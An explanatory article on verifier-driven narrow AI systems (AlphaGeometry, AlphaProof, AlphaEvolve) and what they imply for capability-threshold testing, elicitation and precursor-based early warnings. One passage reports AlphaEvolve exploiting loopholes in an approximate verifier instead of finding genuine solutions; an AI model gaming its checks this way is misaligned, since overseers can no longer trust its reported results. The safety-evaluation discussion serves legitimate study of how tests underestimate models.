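# Narrow AI Systems That Outperform Experts, and What They Mean for Capability Thresholds

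## Verifiers, narrow systems and capability thresholds

A *narrow system* is an AI system with high skill on one class of problem and little or none outside it. Some narrow systems match or beat human experts at their one kind of problem. The best-documented of these come from Google DeepMind: AlphaGeometry proves theorems in plane geometry, AlphaProof writes computer-checkable proofs in other branches of mathematics, and AlphaEvolve modifies computer programs to improve a numerical score. AI companies look for dangerous abilities mainly by testing general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chat assistants. People who work on AI safety disagree about how much those tests reveal about narrow systems.

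AlphaGeometry, AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve share a design. A model, called the *generator*, proposes candidate answers. A program called the *verifier* decides whether each candidate is good or gives it a score, without human involvement. A search procedure uses the results to choose what to try next. A system that runs these three parts in a loop is a *verifier-driven system*. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), which tests AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, mostly calls the verifier an "evaluator".

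### The loop on a small example

In mathematics, a graph is a set of points with lines, called edges, between some of them. Suppose the task is to draw as many edges as possible among six points without forming a triangle (three points all joined to one another). The verifier, a few lines of code, checks all 20 triples of points, rejects the graph if any triple forms a triangle, and otherwise returns the number of edges.

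The generator might start with the six points in a ring, each joined to its two neighbours. This drawing has six edges and no triangles, so its score is 6. The generator next proposes an extra edge between two points that share a neighbour, but this closes a triangle and the verifier rejects the drawing. It then tries an edge between two opposite points instead. The new drawing passes with a score of 7 and replaces the old one. Joining the other two pairs of opposite points raises the score to 9, after which any further edge would close a triangle.

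With a different start, a search that only adds edges can get stuck. If the first proposal joins one point to the other five and adds nothing else, it scores 5, and any extra edge makes a triangle. Practical search procedures therefore keep a pool of candidates, or sometimes accept a worse one to escape a dead end. Georgiev and colleagues describe a harder version of the puzzle, with 50 points and a ban on four-sided loops as well as triangles, in which a graph that breaks the rules loses points instead of being rejected outright. In that setting, AlphaEvolve's generator rewrites programs that draw graphs or search for them, rather than drawing the graphs itself.

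The verifier in the six-point puzzle confirms that a drawing has nine edges and no triangle, but it does not prove that every drawing with ten edges contains a triangle. That follows from Mantel's theorem of 1907, which puts the maximum number of edges without a triangle for *n* points at *n*²/4, rounded down.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

With 50 points there are 1,225 possible edges, and so 2^1225 possible graphs. That number has 369 digits, so nobody can go through them all. But a computer can check any one graph for triangles in a fraction of a second, by looking at 19,600 triples of points.

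In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives sudoku as a familiar example of a problem that is slow to solve but quick to check. The mathematician John D. Cook (2024) gives two more examples in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*. In encryption, finding a solution is practically impossible, but confirming one takes a split second. With differential equations, a student may guess a solution by any means and then justify it by substituting it into the equation. Cook concludes that an unreliable generator is acceptable when checking is much easier than generating.

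If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A generator that is right once in a thousand tries has a 63% chance of success after 1,000 tries and a better than 99% chance after 5,000. Without a verifier, someone would have to find a right answer among thousands of wrong ones by hand. The formula overstates the chances for real systems, since one model's tries tend to repeat the same mistakes, and more tries don't help if *p* is zero.

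Nobody has proved that finding a solution can be fundamentally harder than checking one. The P versus NP problem is whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Bonato, in *The P vs NP problem*, counts it among the most central unsolved questions in mathematics and computer science. Some properties are also hard to check. A program can test whether a function is positive at ten thousand sample points, but this doesn't show that it is positive everywhere. Where Georgiev and colleagues' verifier approximated such a condition, AlphaEvolve sometimes found loopholes in the check instead of genuine solutions, because a verifier-driven system optimises whatever the verifier measures, which may differ slightly from what its user wanted.

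Verifiers also differ in what they return. A proof checker returns only a yes or a no. In Lean, for example, mathematicians write statements and proofs in a programming language so that a computer can check every step. The checker rejects a proof with one gap just as it rejects a page of nonsense, so a rejection alone gives the search little guidance. A scoring verifier returns a number. If the task is to pack circles into a square, the number might be the density, which is the share of the square that the circles cover. An increase from 0.81 to 0.82 is progress that the search can build on.

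It also matters how finely a score distinguishes between attempts. For a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch one another, Georgiev and colleagues scored the distances between the cylinders rather than counting how many touched, and the search was faster and more successful. A score usually can't settle a question for good, as a proof accepted by Lean does. If a search reaches a density of 0.82, for example, 0.83 may still be possible.

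### What "surpassing experts" can mean

Claims that a system outperforms experts run together at least three achievements.

One way to outperform experts is to beat the best published result. In the AlphaEvolve trial, the system lowered an upper bound on a constant from additive combinatorics, a branch of number theory, from 1.50992 to 1.5032. Nobody had published a better figure, so in this sense the system surpassed every expert. How impressive that is depends on how hard the experts had tried. Georgiev and colleagues write that human experts using more traditional methods could probably have matched some of the improvements. They also write that AlphaEvolve is best at finding constructions that were already within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had spent the time to find.

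Another threshold is beating a typical specialist. To test this, a group of specialists and the system attempt the same tasks under comparable conditions, and the system must do better than most of the group. A published record can't replace this comparison, because it is the best result a whole field has achieved over years, and a typical specialist may do far worse. A system can therefore beat most specialists without setting a record.

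The last is matching a specialist faster or more cheaply. On most of the 67 problems, AlphaEvolve only rediscovered the best known solution. But setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average, and Georgiev and colleagues expect that a traditional approach from scratch would have taken significantly longer. They add that AlphaEvolve always did much better when its user knew the problem's field, so some of the expertise behind these results came from the user.

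A system that matches experts cheaply can matter as much for safety as one that outperforms them. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, note that even a system below human level could attract attackers if it let them automate attacks on a new scale. Later sections state which of these achievements each result supports.

### Two kinds of narrowness

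AlphaGeometry is narrow because Google DeepMind trained the system's language model for geometry. On its own, the model can write steps in geometry proofs and little else.

AlphaEvolve is narrow for a different reason. Its generator is a general-purpose language model, but its verifier confines the system to problems whose answers a program can score. Georgiev and colleagues say that it is not a general-purpose solver even within mathematics, and that it sometimes struggles when there is no smooth score to optimize. Yet a user can apply the same system to a new subject by writing a new verifier, perhaps in an afternoon. The narrowness comes from the *harness* (the tools, context and control loop around a model), which is much easier to change than the model's training.

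The distinction affects what a safety test can detect. An evaluator can ask AlphaEvolve's underlying model about computer security or biology, as with any other chat assistant, but asking a geometry model about those subjects would reveal nothing useful.

### How a threshold assessment works

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines a capability threshold as a capability, named in advance, at which a developer considers additional safety measures necessary. A *threshold assessment* is a test of whether an AI system has reached a capability level at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. Developers run most of these assessments on their own models, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also test some. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with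 published safety policies, nine of which set capability thresholds.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes how the company sets capability thresholds and tests models against them. The company first identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause a given harm, then sets the threshold at the smallest set of capabilities the model would need. Before a new model's first release outside the company, staff run "early warning evaluations" based on those paths. They assess later versions again when capabilities have risen enough to undermine the earlier judgement. The company also sets an alert threshold slightly below the actual one. When a model crosses the alert threshold, the company analyses it more closely and prepares a response plan, ideally while the model is still some way below the actual threshold.

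*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that its member companies had converged on nearly the same capability threshold for biological weapons. A model crosses it by significantly helping people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they could use. An uplift study can test this by comparing what people achieve with and without the model. A model could cross this threshold without surpassing experts, by explaining what every specialist already knows. Several companies add a higher threshold for helping trained experts create something new, but the Forum reported full consensus only on the threshold for non-experts.

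All such results depend on *elicitation*, the effort an evaluator makes to bring out the best a model can do. This can include better prompts, more tools, repeated attempts or extra training. In its 2024 testing guidelines, METR recommended giving the model the best available tools and scaffolding (an older word for much of the harness), including at least a command line and room to reason step by step. The UK's AI Security Institute explains in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that good elicitation keeps evaluators from underestimating a model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, says that dangerous-capability tests are valuable only if elicitation is sufficient.

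A case from computer security shows how far a test can underestimate a model. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of memory bug. Barnett and Thiergart report that when a project called Naptime put the same model in a better harness, the model exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them in several attempts. They conclude that a test can establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but never an upper bound. OpenAI's policy, which METR quotes, also treats any one-time elicitation result as a lower bound.

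### Precursor tasks

Testing a dangerous task directly may be unsafe or illegal, and a positive result would come only after the model had the capability. Evaluators therefore also use *precursor tasks*, easier tasks that a model is assumed to master before the dangerous one, as an early warning. When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced its framework, it planned to run its early warning tests often enough to be alerted before a model reached a threshold.

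Pistillo and Stix (2024) illustrate the reasoning in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* with the example of a burglar. To empty a vault, the burglar needs locksmithing skills, which require skill with tools, good hand-eye coordination and knowledge of how locks work. More basically, the burglar must be able to see or feel the vault. Each of these is a "but for" skill, meaning that the theft is impossible without it. An observer who sees the simpler skills appear one after another can warn others before the vault is opened.

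The reasoning holds for a thief who works as thieves usually do. But a machine could open the same vault with no knowledge of locks by trying every combination. The machine is a very crude generator, and the lock is its verifier, since the door either opens or stays shut. The machine also has precursors (it has to turn a dial quickly and accurately), but they differ from the thief's, and the observer would have to know to look for them.

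Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing critic of the field's safety methods, make the objection in general terms. The method assumes that precursors exist, and that evaluators can measure and detect them before the dangerous capability emerges. But the dangerous capability may follow its precursor so quickly that both appear between two tests. A single underlying change may also produce both at once, and Barnett and Thiergart say improved elicitation could do this. Adding a search procedure and a verifier to an existing model is one way to improve elicitation. Their argument shows that the warning can fail, but only evidence about actual systems can establish how often it does.

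When a developer tests whether its chat assistant gives novices dangerous help, the results are informative about that assistant with the tools the evaluators thought to provide. They do not cover a separate model trained for one scientific task, and they may be a poor guide to what the same assistant can do once someone else adds a verifier and lets it make a hundred thousand attempts.

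## How AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof find proofs

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced AlphaGeometry and tested it on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for the world's strongest pre-university mathematicians. The program has two parts that take turns. A *symbolic deduction engine* uses fixed rules to work out everything that follows from the known facts. If this doesn't produce a proof, a small language model adds a point to the diagram and the engine tries again.

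AlphaProof mainly handles algebra and number theory. It writes proofs in Lean one step at a time, and its neural network learns from the steps that worked. In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaProof and a newer version of AlphaGeometry had together reached a silver medallist's score on that year's IMO problems.

### The deduction engine

AlphaGeometry's deduction engine starts from the facts in the problem, written as short statements such as "A, B and C lie on one line" or "AB = CD". It applies a list of if-then rules, adds whatever follows, and repeats until nothing new appears. The set of facts it reaches is called the *deduction closure*. If the closure contains the statement to prove, the engine traces back the steps that led there and prints them as a proof.

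If-then rules are poorly suited to arithmetic on angles and lengths, so Trinh and colleagues added an algebraic component. It writes every known equality as a linear equation and solves the system by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for simultaneous linear equations. Taking logarithms makes equations between ratios linear, so AB/CD = EF/GH becomes log AB − log CD = log EF − log GH.

Suppose *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the logarithms of four lengths, and the engine has the equations *a* − *b* = *b* − *c* and *d* − *c* = *a* − *d*. Rearranging gives *a* + *c* = 2*b* and *a* + *c* = 2*d*, so *b* = *d*, and the segments for *b* and *d* are equally long. The engine passes that fact back to the geometric rules, which may now apply to triangles they didn't apply to before. The two components alternate until neither adds a new fact, which takes a few seconds to a few minutes.

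AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine writes nearly the whole proof as well as verifying it. The language model only suggests points to add to the diagram, so a bad suggestion wastes time but can't lead to a false proof.

### A short proof with one added point

The engine can only reason about points already in the diagram, and many proofs need a point that isn't in the problem statement. Trinh and colleagues illustrate this with the task of proving that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle ABC where AB = AC.

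1. The engine runs on the premise AB = AC. It exhausts its rules without reaching the goal.
2. The language model proposes a new point: D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine runs again and notes that BD = DC and that B, D and C lie on one line.
4. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three pairs of equal sides: AB = AC, BD = DC, and the side AD, which they share. They are therefore congruent, and angle ABD equals angle ACD.
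5. Since D lies on BC, these are the angles at B and C.

The hard part is choosing D, because there are infinitely many points one could add and nearly all of them are useless. Earlier programs relied on hand-written rules of thumb. AlphaGeometry's model learns to guess, and a search explores many guesses at once. In each of up to 16 rounds, the model generates 32 alternative constructions for every diagram the search has kept, and the search then keeps the 512 sequences the model rates most probable. The search uses the model's probabilities because the engine's output is only a yes or a no, which can't rank the failures.

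### Training on theorems that no person wrote

A model could learn from human proofs how to add points, but very few geometry proofs exist in computer-readable form, so Trinh and colleagues generated their own. They drew nearly a billion random sets of starting facts and had the engine deduce what followed from each. For every conclusion, a traceback procedure then found the smallest set of premises the proof needed.

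Some of these proofs use points that the conclusion doesn't involve. In one of the paper's examples, the engine proves that line HA is perpendicular to line BC using two other points, D and E. Stating the theorem doesn't require D or E, so the procedure moves them from the premises into the proof, as if a solver had thought of adding them. This produces examples of inventing points, which the engine can't do itself.

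Trinh and colleagues generated theorems and proofs for 72 hours on 100,000 processors. After removing duplicates, they had 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which included added points. They trained the language model from scratch on the whole set, then trained it further on the 9 million. The model has a vocabulary of 757 symbols and 151 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), far fewer than a chat assistant has.

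### The score on 30 olympiad problems

AlphaGeometry solved 25 of the 30 problems in its test set, all IMO geometry problems from 2000 onwards. The best earlier program, which uses an algebraic technique called Wu's method, solved 10. An average gold medallist would have solved 25.9, according to *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), so the first AlphaGeometry fell just short of that level.

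The language model contributed less than the gap between 10 and 25 suggests. The new engine solved 14 problems alone and 18 with human-written rules for adding points. Sinha and colleagues later combined Wu's method with the same engine, and Chervonyi and colleagues list that combination, which uses no language model, at 21. The cleanest comparison is between the engine alone, which solved 14 problems, and the same engine with the trained language model, which solved 25. When Trinh and colleagues had GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose model of the time, suggest the points instead, the total was only 15, so training on the right examples mattered far more in this setting than general ability.

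AlphaGeometry still did well with a smaller search or less training data. It solved 21 problems when its search kept 8 candidates instead of 512, and also solved 21 when trained on a fifth of the data.

The comparison with medallists is approximate. People had translated the problems into AlphaGeometry's language, which could express about three-quarters of the IMO's non-combinatorial geometry problems. Contestants can earn part marks, which Trinh and colleagues converted into fractions of a problem, while a program either solves a problem or doesn't. A real medal also depends on algebra, combinatorics and number theory.

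### What AlphaGeometry 2 changed

The first AlphaGeometry's formal language had nine types of statement. It couldn't express questions such as "find the angle", sums of several lengths, or claims about how one point moves as another does. Chervonyi and colleagues added these and also allowed problems in which a point must meet more conditions than a simple construction can satisfy. The language's coverage of IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024 rose from 66% to 88%.

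They also rewrote the engine, which cut the average running time on a test set of 25 problems from about 1,180 seconds to under 3.5. The new version can also handle points that have different names but turn out to be the same, which allows a common trick. Suppose lines *a* and *b* meet at X, and the task is to prove that X lies on a circle. Because this may be hard to show directly, the model can instead propose a point X′ where line *a* crosses the circle. If the engine then proves that X′ also lies on *b*, X′ must be the point where *a* and *b* meet, which is X, so X is on the circle.

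The training set grew to about 300 million theorems, with diagrams up to twice as large and proofs up to ten times as long. Half of the proofs used added points, up from 9%. The new language models use the architecture of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model family, but most were trained only on geometry data. Chervonyi and colleagues also took a Gemini model that was already good at mathematics and trained it on the same geometry data. It solved no more problems than a model of the same size trained from scratch, but it suggested slightly different points, which made it useful in combination with other models.

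AlphaGeometry 2 runs several searches at once, some wide and shallow, others narrow and deep, using different models. When an attempt fails, the engine saves any facts it proved about the original diagram to a shared database that every other search can use.

Chervonyi and colleagues turned the 45 IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024 into 50 formal ones. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of them, compared with 27 for its predecessor and 40.9 for an average gold medallist. Its language couldn't express six of the remaining eight, and it tried and failed to solve the other two. It also solved every problem in the older set of 30.

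Much of the score comes from trying many suggestions. The engine solved 16 of the 50 problems without added points, and the full system solved another 26 with them. When the language models gave only their most probable suggestion, with no search, they solved two of those 26. With 32 varied suggestions they solved nine, and the full search solved all 26.

The system led the average gold medallist by only about one problem in 50, and the test wasn't blind because the developers had extended the language with these past problems in mind. It solved 20 of 30 problems chosen from the hardest that experts had nominated for the IMO but that were never used. IMO gold medallists are also gifted school students, not professional geometers.

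Chervonyi and colleagues make a bolder claim about style, reporting that their own geometry experts saw "superhuman creativity" in many of the solutions. One example is a problem nominated in 2009, for which they knew only of solutions by heavy computation or by contradiction. AlphaGeometry 2 proved it using only angles and ratios, after adding a dozen points that few people would think of drawing. The proof is certainly unusual, but the system's engine has no complex numbers or trigonometry, so it could proceed only by adding points.

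### How Lean turns a proof into a series of moves

AlphaGeometry's engine works because plane geometry needs only a few kinds of statement. Other branches of mathematics need far more, so Google DeepMind used Lean for those. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., *Nature*, November 2025) describes the resulting system, AlphaProof.

A person proving a theorem in Lean sees a *proof state*, which lists the goals that remain to be proved and the facts available for proving them. The person types a command called a *tactic*, and Lean either carries it out and shows the new state or reports an error. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

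A proof that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, starts with that claim as its only goal. The tactic for mathematical induction replaces it with two goals. The first is to prove that zero odd numbers add up to 0, which is immediate. The second is to assume that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*² and prove that adding the next one, 2*n* + 1, gives (*n* + 1)². One step uses the assumption to replace the sum of the first *n* odd numbers with *n*², and a tactic for algebraic identities then proves that *n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)².

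Tactics can be powerful, and an olympiad proof may need very few. In Problem 2 of the 2020 IMO, four positive numbers *a* ≥ *b* ≥ *c* ≥ *d* add up to 1, and contestants must prove that (*a* + 2*b* + 3*c* + 4*d*)*a*ᵃ*b*ᵇ*c*ᶜ*d*ᵈ is less than 1.

AlphaProof's proof first uses a known inequality between averages to show that the product of the four powers is at most *a*² + *b*² + *c*² + *d*². It then calls an automatic tactic for inequalities, with a few algebraic hints, to complete the proof. Most of the other proofs in the paper's supplement run to dozens of dense lines that Lean accepts but even a Lean user would struggle to follow.

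### From one million problems to 80 million

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters, according to the supplement. (*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) gives 30 billion, apparently by mistake.) The network first learned from 300 billion tokens, or word fragments, of code and mathematical text, and then from 300,000 examples of a proof state paired with the tactic a person had used next. These examples came from Mathlib, the large library of mathematics that volunteers have written in Lean.

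Imitation is limited by the examples available, so the network had to practise on problems to improve further. Too few problems were written in Lean, so Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini to translate ordinary mathematical problems into it. Chen and Jiang report that this model turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million formal statements.

Many of the translations into Lean were wrong, but this mattered little for training. A mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that can usually be proved or disproved, and Lean can check either kind of attempt. AlphaProof tried to disprove the statement in half of its training attempts. Translation errors matter much more when someone wants the answer to the original problem.

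A scheduling program chose which statements AlphaProof practised on. Chen and Jiang write that it favoured those AlphaProof had never solved or solved only some of the time. According to the supplement, a statement in the "interesting" category had a weight of 1, an undecided one 0.1, one that AlphaProof could reliably prove 0.001, and a disproved one zero. Each failure also increased the search effort for the next attempt by 17%, starting from 250 simulated steps and rising to a maximum of 16,000.

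Whenever AlphaProof found a proof or disproof, Lean checked it without human help, and the steps became new training examples. Training on these examples strengthened the network, so it could prove or disprove harder statements, which produced more examples. This is *reinforcement learning*, in which a system improves through trial and error, guided by a reward.

### Searching among tactics

AlphaProof's search is based on that of AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go through self-play. A proof state corresponds to a board position, a tactic corresponds to a move, and Lean enforces the rules. For each state, the network produces a *policy*, which assigns a probability to each possible tactic, and a *value*, which estimates how many steps remain. Each tactic counts as −1, so a state about five steps from the end has a value near −5, and a hopeless one has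 a very low value.

The search builds a tree of states. Starting from the theorem, it follows promising tactics until it reaches a state it hasn't explored. There the network suggests new tactics, Lean runs them, and the network estimates the value of each resulting state. The search passes these estimates back up the tree and starts again from the theorem.

To decide which tactic to follow, an AlphaZero-style search gives each one a score. In its standard form the score is

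*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*).

Here *Q* is the average value found so far after playing the tactic, *P* is the policy's probability for it, *N* is the number of visits to the current state, *n* is the number of times the search has tried this tactic, and *c* is a constant. The first term favours tactics that have worked well. The second favours tactics that have a high probability under the policy but have rarely been tried, and it shrinks with each try. AlphaProof uses a variant of this rule.

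AlphaProof can't list every possible tactic the way a chess program lists legal moves, because a tactic is a piece of text and there are unlimited possibilities. Instead, it samples six tactics at a time from its policy and draws more for states that the search keeps revisiting.

Induction, as in the example of the odd numbers, shows another difference from chess, because it leaves two goals open and a proof must settle both. Chen and Jiang explain that AlphaProof marks such a split with a special node, which takes the value of its hardest goal. If one goal looks two steps from the end and the other nine, the node's value is −9. An average would be misleading, since one easy goal could hide an impossible one. Although the search looks for the best of several alternative tactics, it works on the hardest goal first when all the goals must be proved.

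### Training on a single problem

When even a long search fails to solve a problem, AlphaProof uses *test-time reinforcement learning*, which means it keeps training while it works on that problem. A language model first writes many variants of the problem, including simpler versions, more general ones, and ones that change one assumption. AlphaProof then practises on the variants and the original, just as it practised on the 80 million statements, and the network adapts to this kind of problem. A trick learned on an easy variant may work on a harder one, and eventually on the original problem.

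The supplement reports how this affected a benchmark of IMO problems written in Lean. It measures computation by the time one TPU, Google's AI chip, would need.

| Effort per problem | Method | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | Search only | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours | Search only | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| 50 TPU-days | Search and test-time training | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
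| 500 TPU-days | Search and test-time training | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

In algebra, test-time training raised the success rate from 53.1% to 72.6%, but it also used a thousand times as much computing. The same starting network can therefore solve many more problems when it is given more computing for each one. These figures don't show how much of the gain came from the training itself rather than the extra computing, because the supplement gives no result for search alone with 50 or 500 TPU-days.

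The gain also varied by subject. On problems from the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates, the rate in number theory rose from 39.5% to 66.7%, but the rate in geometry fell slightly, from 39.5% to 35%. Results in combinatorics stayed weak on the IMO benchmark even with the largest budget.

### The 2024 olympiad

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how the company tested AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 on the six problems of that year's IMO. People first translated the problems into formal language. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, AlphaProof generated candidate answers and then tried to prove or disprove them in Lean.

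AlphaProof solved Problems 1 and 6, both in algebra, and Problem 2, in number theory. Problem 6 was the hardest of the contest, and only five of the 609 contestants solved it. AlphaGeometry 2 solved Problem 4, the only geometry problem, within 19 seconds of receiving the formal version. Its language model added one point, chosen to form a right angle, which created the pairs of similar triangles that the proof needed. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems, Problems 3 and 5, which is unsurprising given AlphaProof's weak results in that subject.

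The mathematicians Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that had selected the problems, marked the solutions by the contest's rules. Each of the four solutions earned the full seven points, for a total of 28 out of 42. Gowers called one non-obvious construction "very impressive" and beyond what he had thought possible at the time.

The systems' total of 28 points was at the top of the silver range, one point below gold. The 58 contestants who won gold, all school students, therefore outscored them. The conditions also favoured the systems. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours and read the problems in ordinary language. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others, and part of the work of understanding each problem had already been done when it was translated into formal language.

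Of the ways to surpass experts, the Problem 6 result comes closest to beating a typical specialist, since fewer than 1% of a highly selected group of contestants solved the problem. But the system that solved it scored zero on both combinatorics problems. General-purpose models working in ordinary language have since surpassed the silver-medal result by reaching gold-medal scores at the IMO.

### The limits of a formal language

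Neither system can work on a problem until a person or another program translates it into the right formal language. Chervonyi and colleagues tried to automate this step for geometry by giving Gemini a few dozen examples. Gemini correctly translated 33 of the 44 problems that AlphaGeometry 2's language can express. The language cannot express inequalities, solid geometry, non-linear equations, or figures with an unspecified number of points, so problems that require them can't be translated.

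Lean is far more expressive and can in principle state almost any mathematical claim, but in practice AlphaProof depends on what people have already added to Mathlib. Chen and Jiang note that the library covers olympiad-style plane geometry poorly, which is why AlphaGeometry 2 handled that subject instead. They see the same obstacle in research mathematics, where the work often consists of defining new concepts and proposing conjectures.

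Neither system can do anything outside mathematics. The first AlphaGeometry's model has a vocabulary of 757 symbols, none of which refer to other subjects. AlphaProof's network learned from a wider range of text, but the system passes all of the network's output to Lean as tactics, and Lean returns an error for anything that isn't a valid tactic.

The methods may be useful in more fields than the systems themselves. Trinh and colleagues list four things needed to repeat AlphaGeometry's approach in another field: a computer implementation of the field's objects and definitions, a way to generate random starting facts, an engine that draws conclusions from them, and a procedure for tracing each conclusion back to its premises. They warn that each takes serious engineering and deep knowledge of the field. Combinatorics, for example, still lacked a good formal description of its objects when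 they wrote. AlphaProof's approach requires less, since Lean already covers much of mathematics, but it still needs a checker that can distinguish correct answers from wrong ones and a very large number of practice problems.

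## How AlphaEvolve improves programs against a score

AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof search for proofs, which are either right or wrong, while AlphaEvolve searches for computer programs, which its verifier scores. Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025 as the successor to FunSearch, a simpler system from 2023.

### FunSearch and the cap set problem

One of FunSearch's main results concerns *cap sets*. A cap set is a collection of points, no three on a line, in a grid where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2 and lines that leave one side re-enter on the opposite side. The problem is to find the largest cap set in a given number of dimensions. In two dimensions, the largest has four of the nine points. Mathematicians know the exact maximum size only up to six dimensions.

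Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, wrote most of the search program by hand. The program starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the highest-priority point that doesn't complete a line. FunSearch rewrote only the function that assigns the priorities, which at first gave every point the same value. In each round, a language model received two earlier versions of the function, sorted by score, and wrote a new one. The verifier then ran the whole program and scored the resulting set by its size.

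FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. Because the answer came as a short program, the researchers could read it, spot a symmetry and write out the construction by hand. Their experiments used about a million samples from Codey, a fast Google model for writing code. The choice of model made little difference, as long as it had been trained on enough code.

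### What AlphaEvolve changed

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) compares its system with FunSearch, which evolved a single Python function of up to about 20 lines. AlphaEvolve can edit an entire file of several hundred lines, in any programming language. FunSearch needed a verifier that finished within 20 minutes on one processor, while AlphaEvolve's can run for hours on many chips at once.

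Longer tests are practical because AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples, whereas FunSearch needed millions. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 compute-hours testing one program. At that rate, testing a thousand programs takes 100,000 compute-hours, but testing a million would take 100 million.

Unlike FunSearch, AlphaEvolve also benefits from stronger language models. The 2025 version used two general-purpose Google models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick suggestions and Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. These models can use long prompts, so a user can include equations, code or whole research papers.

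AlphaEvolve can optimise several scores at once, which often helps even when the user cares about only one. Novikov and colleagues suggest that programs which do well on different scores tend to work in different ways, giving the language model more varied examples to draw on.

### One cycle of the loop

The user supplies a description of the problem, a starting program and a verifier, and marks the parts of the program that AlphaEvolve may change. The starting program has to run, but it can be as crude as a function that always returns the same number.

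Novikov and colleagues illustrate the loop with a program that trains an image classifier. The verifier scores the program partly by the share of images the classifier labels correctly.

1. AlphaEvolve draws a parent program from its database, along with other programs to serve as inspiration. In the example, the parent labels 86.2% of the images correctly and an earlier program 79.6%.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores, the instructions and any background the user has supplied.
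3. The language model writes a set of edits, each consisting of a passage from the parent and its replacement. Here the model doubles the number of blocks in the neural network from three to six and switches to a training method that does more to prevent overfitting.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the verifier on the new program. The verifier can begin with small, cheap tests and drop a program that does badly on them.
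5. The new program goes into the database with its score, where it may become a parent in a later cycle.

AlphaEvolve combines two standard methods to stop near-copies of the highest-scoring program from filling its database. The first divides the programs into "islands" that evolve separately. FunSearch also did this, and it periodically cleared the worst half of its islands and restarted each with a copy of a good program from another island. The second method, MAP-Elites, keeps the best program of each of several types. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to cryptography, gives program length and code complexity as examples of traits that might define a type. If programs are sorted by length, a short program can survive alongside a longer one with a better score.

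The loop improves the programs in the database but doesn't train the Gemini language models, which remain unchanged after thousands of cycles. Novikov and colleagues mention training future models on AlphaEvolve's results as a natural next step.

### Search mode and generalizer mode

The Hoffman–Singleton graph, in which every point has exactly seven neighbours, is the best possible solution to the puzzle with 50 points and no triangles or four-sided loops. Like many orderly objects, it can be described in a short program, while the many messy graphs on which an ordinary search gets stuck may have no short description. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that searching among programs steers AlphaEvolve away from the messy graphs and towards the orderly ones.

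Evolving programs that write down an answer is slow, because a call to a language model takes far longer than adding an edge to a graph. In *search mode*, AlphaEvolve instead evolves programs that search for an answer. It gives each program the best object so far and a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on it. The program's score is the score of the best object it finds. If a program can test 10,000 graphs a second, one call to the language model leads to a million tests in 100 seconds.

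The programs that score best early in a run tend to make large changes to a poor starting object, while those that score best later fine-tune one that is already nearly optimal. The final answer may therefore come from a chain of specialised programs that nobody fully understands, but a mathematician can still check and study the answer.

In *generalizer mode*, AlphaEvolve has to write one program that solves a problem at every size. The verifier runs the program on a range of sizes and combines the results. Georgiev and colleagues found this harder than search mode, but it produced some of their most interesting results.

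One of these concerns *Kakeya sets*, which contain a complete line in every direction. The aim is to make them as small as possible. Georgiev and colleagues worked in a finite grid with *p* points along each side, where *p* is prime and lines again wrap around. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction with at most *p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8 points for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For *p* = 5, that is 53 of the grid's 125 points. The best earlier construction had the same first two terms, so AlphaEvolve improved only the smaller terms that follow them.

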